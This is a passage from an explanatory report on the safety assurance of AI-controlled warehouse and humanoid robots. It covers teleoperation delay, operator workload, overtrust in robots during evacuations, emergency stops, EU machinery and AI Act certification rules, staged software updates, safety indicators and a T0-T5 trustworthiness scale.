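Remote control adds delay. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people drove a mobile robot significantly more slowly and less accurately once the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. At the warehouse robot's top speed, an image that is 300 milliseconds old shows the robot 45 cm behind its real position. Operators also have to return control to the vehicle, and an expert consulted for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) stressed that the vehicle must tell them when it can drive itself again.

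The number of robots per person is harder to settle. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), each participant supervised one simulated robot and could intervene once per mission, so the experiment can't show what happens when several robots need help. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the workload from tests with a single robot arm:

$$\rho_N = N\,\frac{T_{\text{int}}}{T_{\text{auto}}}$$

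Here $N$ is the number of robots, $T_{\text{int}}$ is the time a person spent helping, and $T_{\text{auto}}$ is the time the robot spent working. With ten robots, one operator would be busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. According to the paper, these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

Suppose each of the 100 warehouse robots requests help once every four hours, and the supervisor takes a minute on average to handle each request. She is then busy 42% of the time. If requests arrive at random and her handling time varies as simple queueing models assume, a robot waits 43 seconds on average, and about one in eight waits more than two minutes. If requests come twice as often, the average wait rises to five minutes.

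Requests sometimes arrive together. If the lights fail and 30 robots stop at once, the last one waits about half an hour. That wait is acceptable only if every robot can wait safely, away from fire exits. The firm could also send some requests to people on the floor. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes a nursing robot whose software assigns each failure to a remote operator or to one in the room, and reports a test with 20 people working in pairs.

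### Trusting a robot that has already failed

Even people with enough information and time may follow a robot when they shouldn't. The best-known experiment on this is *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, mostly students, followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" steered by a hidden researcher to a meeting room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. For others, it stopped, and a researcher told them it had broken down.

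The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked exit they had come in through. Robinette said all of them followed it, no matter how badly it had performed earlier. People questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions toward a dark room blocked by furniture.

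Following the robot could have been reasonable, because the volunteers had little time and a robot labelled as an emergency guide might have had information about a fire near the main entrance. But that reasoning doesn't apply to those who had just heard that the robot was broken. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people did not follow a faulty robot in earlier virtual experiments, where nobody was in physical danger. It suggests that people in danger may shift responsibility onto the machine. A firm therefore can't rely on a questionnaire or a calm training session to predict what its workers will do in a fire.

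Better explanations may not stop people from relying too much on a robot. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what participants remembered. Many were still likely to follow its recommendations when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference, whether its transparency was low or high.

In the warehouse, overtrust will probably look more ordinary. A picker who has seen the robots stop for her many times will step in front of one without looking, perhaps when its scanner is dirty. Telling her about the fault is useful, but the robot should also stay still until someone cleans the scanner. During a fire alarm, the robots should park clear of the exits and give no directions. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people may wait for a robot before leaving.

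### Stop buttons and untrained bystanders

People working near a robot need an emergency stop within reach. If a warehouse robot pins a worker against a shelf, he can't reach a button on its far side, and a supervisor 40 metres away would need 25 seconds to walk there. The firm operating the robot should put buttons on every side of it and give workers a portable stop. The robot should also stop if it loses the portable stop's signal. Each portable stop should clearly show which robots it controls. Workers near a humanoid also need to know whether the button makes it sit down or fall over.

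Visitors won't know any of this. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry pots of coffee and residents call out orders. A resident with poor hearing may miss a spoken warning, and one with dementia may forget it. A toddler can't read "turning left" and may walk toward a flashing light because it is interesting. The participants in the museum study were between 19 and 69 years old, so we can learn little from it about toddlers or care home residents like these.

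The makers of such robots should show in the safety case that the robot is acceptably safe even if bystanders ignore every signal. Signals can still make people more comfortable. Care staff need separate training and a way to stop the robot from wherever they are working.

### When oversight counts as a safety measure

Stanford Law School writes that human oversight requires enough information, time, training and authority, and that a supervisor who can't intervene in practice offers little protection. An assessor can ask for evidence of each:

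- Information: the supervisor has a view of the danger that doesn't depend on the same blocked camera as the VLA.
- Time: even slow responses during a busy shift leave enough time for the robot to stop.
- Training: she has practised with the faults she is supposed to handle, including several at once.
- Authority: she can stop the fleet without asking anyone, and the firm doesn't penalise her for unnecessary stops.

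The engineers can then measure how often she succeeds. Suppose the firm stages 60 unannounced drills in which a worker asks to restart a jammed robot while a dummy's hand is still inside. If the supervisors refuse every time, the firm can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one case in 20. That result belongs in the assurance case, but it isn't enough by itself. If this situation occurred ten times a year, up to 0.5 unsafe restarts a year could get through, and the whole fleet is allowed only 0.4 serious injuries. The robot should therefore also restart at a speed that is safe for a trapped hand. For work underneath a machine, as in the Goseong accident, each worker can put a personal padlock on the power switch, so that nobody can restart the machine until everyone has come out.

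Oversight shifts blame without reducing risk when an assurance case relies on a person to do something she can't do. If the case names the supervisor as the protection for the kneeling cleaner but she has only half a second to react, the cleaner is no safer, and after an accident the firm can blame the supervisor for failing to press a button. An assessor can check whether the supervisor reduces the risk by removing her from the argument and recalculating it. If the firm has no measurements to show how much the risk rises without her, she shouldn't count as a safety measure.

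## Certification, updates and withdrawal of approval

An assessor's opinion that the assurance case for the warehouse robots is convincing has no legal force by itself. Before the robots start work, several parties have to sign separate documents, each covering only part of the judgement that the robots are safe.

### Declarations, certificates and the check on site

In the EU, the manufacturer of a machine assesses its risks, collects the test reports in a technical file, declares that the machine meets the legal requirements and attaches the CE marking. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines this marking as the manufacturer's indication that the machine conforms, so a CE mark on a robot doesn't prove that an outsider has examined it.

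For a few kinds of machine, the maker must also involve a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Many makers hire a testing company even when no law requires it, because customers ask for a certificate. The certificate confirms that a particular product met particular parts of a standard when the company tested it.

The integrator then assesses the robot as it will be used, including its gripper, boxes and speeds and the people around it. ISO 10218 makes the same division, with Part 1 covering the robot and Part 2 covering the application that an integrator builds with it. EU law has a similar category, "partly completed machinery", for an assembly that can't perform a specific application by itself, which plausibly includes a bare robot arm. Whoever adds the gripper and the task completes the machine, and a firm that builds a machine for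 its own use counts as the manufacturer. If the warehouse's own technicians bolted an arm to a wheeled base, the warehouse firm would have to sign the declaration.

### What the Mantis MR-1 certificate covers

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026), a February press release, announces the first certified high-speed industrial arm that works without a fence. The arm reaches 900 mm, carries 5 kg and moves at up to 10 metres per second. It detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed. SGS Fimko, the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS, issued the certification.

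| What the company announced | What a buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|
| Certification to ISO 10218-1 | Whether the arm is safe with a particular gripper, load and layout, which Part 2 covers |
| Certification to ISO 13849-1, with all safety features at performance level (PL) d | Whether these features suit the site, and which people and postures the sensors detect |
| 47 safety functions, compared with 17 in common robots | Which of them the application needs |
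| Monitoring for "dynamic objects" | Whether a person who stands still counts as one |
| CE marking | Who signs for the finished installation |

The number of safety functions is a poor measure of safety, because PL d applies to each function separately and adding functions doesn't reduce the number of dangerous failures. If a fleet like the warehouse's had 47 functions that only just met this level and failed independently, each would add 0.4 dangerous failures a year across the fleet, for a total of about 19. The true figure is probably much lower because the functions share parts.

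The speed also leaves the integrator with a lot to do. If the arm can carry its full load at 10 metres per second, the load alone would have 250 joules of kinetic energy at that speed, compared with about 150 for the whole warehouse robot at top speed. A box that slipped from the gripper would keep that energy even if the arm stopped reliably.

Mantis credits "proprietary Physical AI" with removing the conflict between speed and safety, but a buyer can't tell from the announcement whether the certified safety functions include a learned model. If they do, the buyer should ask how the assessor established the model's rate of dangerous failures. If they don't, the certificate provides little information about the learned part of the product.

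The announcement also omits the edition of ISO 10218-1, although the 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements. These matter for physical safety because an intruder could remotely disable a protection by changing a speed limit. In the same month, SGS confirmed that a series of Dobot robot arms met the 2025 edition's cybersecurity requirements. Its Guangzhou laboratory assessed threat modelling, access control, secure communication, configuration protection, port and interface management, and secure software updates. A salesperson could call both the Mantis and the Dobot arm "certified to ISO 10218", but the Dobot document covers only cybersecurity.

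A certificate like the MR-1's is still useful because the integrator doesn't have to repeat the fault analysis of the electronics and can spend the time assessing grippers, shelves and people.

### EU law on learned safety functions

According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Dealers may still sell machines placed on the market before then. The regulation excludes many household appliances, so a maker of home robots first has to establish whether its product is one of them.

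The regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories of machinery, according to a European Parliament summary. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether the functions are in a component sold separately or built into a machine.

The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" technically. The term seems to mean a model that keeps learning after the sale, but Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that a model with fixed parameters may also count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. The European Commission is writing a guide to the regulation. As of November 2026, its cybersecurity chapter had been approved, but its explanations of AI safety functions and autonomous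 mobile machines were unfinished, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which must record events automatically, come with instructions that explain their limits, and allow people to oversee and stop them. Providers must also monitor their systems after the sale and report serious incidents. Perlo and colleagues complained in 2025 that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlapped confusingly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since stopped most of these duties from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead.

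| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in products such as lifts and toys; latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

The warehouse robot would probably not be high-risk. *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), a British government paper on the effects in Northern Ireland, gives two conditions. The AI must be a safety component, and the machine must belong to a category for which the Machinery Regulation requires third-party assessment. Such a category counts even if makers can avoid the assessment by following harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way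 to meet the law. The VLA could meet the first condition, because the Omnibus counts any component whose malfunction endangers people as a safety component. But the robot doesn't fall into a machine-learning category, because its safety functions use a laser scanner and conventional software.

If the maker let a learned person detector overrule the scanner, the same robot could meet both high-risk conditions. The law sensibly gives makers a reason to keep safety functions simple. Its weakness is that no outsider has to check how the maker handles mistakes outside those functions, such as the VLA leaving a box halfway over the edge of a shelf. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk conditions at present.

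Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change because AI now performs a growing number of safety-critical functions. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but the Commission has until August 2028 to put the detailed requirements into effect, so the Machinery Regulation may apply without them for up to 18 months.

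In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation has its own logging rules. Makers must enable a record of the safety-software versions uploaded after the sale, for five years after each upload. For autonomous or self-evolving machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for a year. These rules probably wouldn't have preserved a record of the 15 left turns that the VLA proposed near the crouching picker, because the VLA isn't a safety system.

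### The United States, China and international standards

US federal law doesn't require makers to have industrial robots certified before selling them. Employers must keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, and inspectors can use industry standards to show that a hazard was recognised. The American automation association A3 publishes R15.06, the US version of ISO 10218. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told ZDNet Korea that standards are not law, but companies have to follow them once customers or regulators demand certification. Pressure from customers works best when the buyer is a large firm with safety engineers, since a cleaner who works for an outside contractor can't demand a certificate from anyone.

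In 2026 China presented its first national system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI. According to the Bulgarian daily 24 Chasa, its six parts cover common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users contributed, under a technical committee of the industry ministry. The part on applications covers operation and maintenance in various settings, which could help people who run robot shows like the one in Xiangyang. But a system of standards doesn't by itself require makers to obtain a certificate. More than 140 Chinese makers presented over 330 humanoid models in 2025, so the system also has a large market to cover.

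ISO 13482 is the main international standard for robots outside industry. It first appeared in 2014 and covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people or help them walk. A humanoid that moved from factory work to a care home would fall under a different set of standards.

ISO is also preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance. The committee found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so it defined the group as robots that can fall over when they lose power, a property that matters for safety. The group includes two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance, but the standard will cover only industrial ones. ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. They aim to publish the standard around May 2028.

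Agility's Digit 5 should reach its first customers about a year earlier. Until the standard exists, an assessor has to judge such a robot largely on its own assurance case. The EU could also make third-party assessment compulsory. The Machinery Regulation allows the Commission to require it for a category of machines that presents a serious risk if, for example, harmonised standards are lacking or existing methods of risk assessment are uncertain. Humanoids that work among people seem to meet both conditions. The Commission bases such decisions partly on data about accidents and "close calls", but member states have to supply these data only every five years. The last deadline was in July 2025, before most humanoids had gone on sale.

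### Which evidence survives a change

All of these documents describe a robot at one moment. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes that can undermine a safety claim without any visible failure, including retraining the model, recalibrating a sensor, changing the network or giving the robot new users. It recommends analysing the effect of each change and repeating only the tests that the change affects. For the warehouse robot, the analysis could look like this:

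| Evidence | New VLA version | New gripper | New warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake tests | Still valid | Repeat if the robot is heavier | Repeat on the new floor |
| Reaction time of the safety controller | Still valid | Still valid | Still valid |
| Scanner tests with people kneeling | Still valid | Check whether the gripper blocks the beam | Repeat among the new shelves |
| Contact-force measurements | Still valid if another component enforces the speed limit | Repeat | Check for new places where a hand could be trapped |
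| Task trials with the VLA | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Counts of how often people kneel or reach | Check for changed habits | Mostly valid | Repeat |
| Drills with supervisors | Repeat if the robot asks for help in new situations | Mostly valid | Repeat with the new staff |

Of the changes in this table, a VLA update invalidates the least evidence, because the main guarantees depend on other parts of the system. If the VLA had to keep the robot away from people, nearly every entry in the first column would be "repeat".

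Even a harmless-looking change, such as a new gripper, can affect many calculations. If the new gripper is 20 cm longer than the old one, a box on the outstretched arm reaches 0.9 metres beyond the scanner instead of 0.7. The robot stops with its scanner 0.8 metres from the kneeling cleaner, so her safety now depends on the low speed limit for an outstretched arm.

Software updates also limit what the injury record can prove. If the supplier replaces the VLA every month, each version runs for about 33,000 hours in the fleet. By the rule of three, a month without serious injuries supports an upper limit of

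$$\frac{3}{33{,}000} \approx 90 \text{ per million robot-hours}$$

when the firm's limit is one. Older hours count toward the new version only if the engineers can show that the relevant behaviour hasn't changed.

The law's threshold for a new assessment is higher than the one in the assurance case. Under the Machinery Regulation, a "substantial modification" is a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. A heavier gripper that requires a counterweight could qualify. A planned VLA update doesn't qualify, even if the new version leaves boxes closer to the edge of a shelf. The firm should therefore follow its assurance case when deciding what to retest. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes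 that anyone who modifies a machine will have to assess the risk.

### Releasing an update in stages

An update can raise a robot's task completion rate and still make the robot more dangerous. Suppose the old and new VLA each attempt 1,000 test tasks, and the new version completes 92% of them instead of 90% but breaks a safety rule in 20 trials instead of 10. The increase in violations could be due to chance, since a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in ten if both versions were equally safe. The engineers should therefore run more trials before deciding. If the new version broke the rule in 100 of 5,000 trials and the old version in 50 of 5,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

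After these tests, the firm can release the new version gradually:

1. The new VLA receives live camera images while the old one drives. Engineers compare the proposals, but they can't observe what would have happened if the robot had followed the new ones.
2. A few robots use the new version in aisles without cleaners, with a supervisor nearby.
3. The same robots work in all permitted aisles and on every shift.
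4. The rest of the fleet follows, in groups, and the old version remains available.

Each stage should address a question that can be answered with the data it collects. Five robots working for two weeks log about 770 hours, which is far too little to draw conclusions about serious injuries. But if the safety filter normally corrects the VLA three times an hour, the engineers expect about 2,300 corrections, and a lasting 10% increase would add 230. If corrections were independent, random variation would typically be only about 50. In practice they come in bursts, as with the crouching picker, so the engineers should count each burst as one event and allow for more variation.

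Staged release works only if the firm controls when updates arrive, so its contract with the supplier should rule out overnight changes. An urgent security fix is harder to stage, because waiting two weeks may leave the fleet open to attack. The firm can keep the robots parked or restrict them to empty aisles while it tests the fix.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, calls for makers to use safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement linked to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. Ordinary business figures, such as boxes per hour, don't show whether the assurance case still holds.

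| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot brakes within 0.9 metres | Daily test stop with a full load | One stop longer than 0.9 metres | Take that robot out of service |
| Robots stay out of aisles with a cleaner | Entries into closed aisles | One entry | Close the area to the whole fleet |
| The fleet meets a kneeling cleaner 1,600 times a year | Monthly count | 200 in a month | Recalculate the risk |
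| The VLA rarely proposes dangerous movements | Filter corrections per hour | Twice the rate in the trial | Return to the old version |
| People rarely come dangerously close | Near misses per month | Six | Investigate and slow the fleet down |

The engineers have to set thresholds for frequent events that detect real changes without constant false alarms. Suppose the fleet averages two near misses a month and they occur independently. A threshold of six would then produce a false alarm in about 1.7% of months, or about once every five years. If the true rate tripled to six a month, the count would reach the threshold in 55% of months, so the firm would usually notice within two months. A threshold of four would detect the change sooner but cause a false alarm about every seven months.

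These indicators are most useful for claims about people's behaviour, which engineers can't control through design. They are also easy to distort. If the firm punishes shifts with many near misses, workers will stop reporting them, and the indicator will improve while the warehouse becomes more dangerous. A sudden fall in reports should therefore be investigated too.

### Incident reports, restriction and recall

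*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording unexpected stops, repeated attempts at a task, abnormal contact and human corrections, as well as accidents. After an incident, people should first make the situation safe and preserve the evidence. Then they should find the technical and organisational causes, correct them and test the correction before the robot returns to work. The survey warns against blaming only the component that made the final visible error.

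The reporting duties are narrower and would not normally cover the near miss with the picker, who walked away unhurt. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a provider generally has 15 days to report a serious incident with a high-risk system, and 10 days if someone has died. The requirements for machinery must reflect these rules by August 2028. In the United States, an employer must report a worker's death within eight hours and an amputation or a stay in hospital within 24. The maker would learn of the near miss only if the contract required the warehouse to pass such reports on. Those reports would also benefit other warehouses with the same filter.

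Correcting one fault can introduce others. After the bus collision in Tallinn, Starship planned software changes. A new rule for reading traffic lights could cause errors at junctions that the robots had previously crossed without trouble, so the engineers need to repeat earlier tests as well as test the accident scenario.

The response should be as wide as the possible cause:

| What happened | Who has to act | Measure |
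|---|---|---|
| One robot brakes too slowly | The warehouse | Stop that robot and inspect the brakes of the others |
| The filter uses old positions | The warehouse and the maker | Restrict every robot with that software |
| A scanner model misses low objects | The maker | Warn all customers and stop deliveries |
| The maker can't correct a serious danger on site | The maker or the authority | Recall the robots |

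The Machinery Regulation distinguishes a withdrawal, which keeps products in the supply chain from reaching users, from a recall, which brings back products that users already have. A remote update that lowers the top speed of warehouse robots is neither, though it may protect people much sooner. It works only if the robots are online and the warehouse accepts the update. If the danger is serious, the maker should be able to confirm that each robot has received the restriction.

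Formal approval often changes last, because testing companies need time to investigate before suspending a certificate, as do authorities before ordering a recall. If a claim about protecting people from serious injury is in doubt, the warehouse firm should restrict the robots the same day, even if every certificate remains valid.

### Trustworthiness levels from T0 to T5

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a scale that can follow such changes. Published in July 2026, it grades how strong a claim the evidence supports for one robot configuration in one use:

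| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim; for example, a prototype that has given impressive demonstrations |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits, under constant human supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills with monitoring, and a person ready to take over |
| T3 | A complete task under tested conditions; the robot recognises in time when it needs help |
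| T4 | Several tasks in a tested domain; the robot handles foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that people maintain through controlled changes to models, tasks and sites |

An assessor considers five dimensions: capability, safety and remaining risk, the technical system, evidence, and governance during use. A strong result in one can't make up for a weak one in another, so the weakest dimension caps the level. If an assessor graded each dimension separately, the overall level could be no higher than

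$$T = \min(T_{\text{capability}},\, T_{\text{safety}},\, T_{\text{system}},\, T_{\text{evidence}},\, T_{\text{governance}})$$

Suppose the warehouse robot earns T3 for capability, safety and evidence, and T4 for its technical system because the safety controller works without the VLA. If the supplier can replace the VLA overnight without new tests, an assessor might give governance only T1. The robot's overall level would then be T1. A better model wouldn't raise it, but a contract that gives the firm control over updates might.

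Taking the minimum is a good rule because it prevents a maker from hiding poor supervision behind high success rates. The grades themselves are much less certain because the survey gives no numerical thresholds. Two competent assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the warehouse's governance deserves T1 or T2. The survey states that the scale is not a certification scheme, and it leaves the thresholds, required tests and conditions for renewal to future standards for each field.

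A higher level also doesn't mean a lower risk of injury, because the scale rises partly with the responsibility the robot takes on. A T1 arm behind a fence may be less likely to hurt anyone than a T4 robot in a busy aisle, so a buyer who compares robots by level alone could choose the more dangerous one.

The most practical part of the proposal is that an assessor may downgrade a robot when evidence expires, monitoring stops working, an incident remains unresolved, or the configuration or operating domain changes. If the system that alerts the warehouse robots to aisles where cleaners are working breaks down, the robots immediately lose their T3 level in those aisles, even though their hardware and software have not changed.
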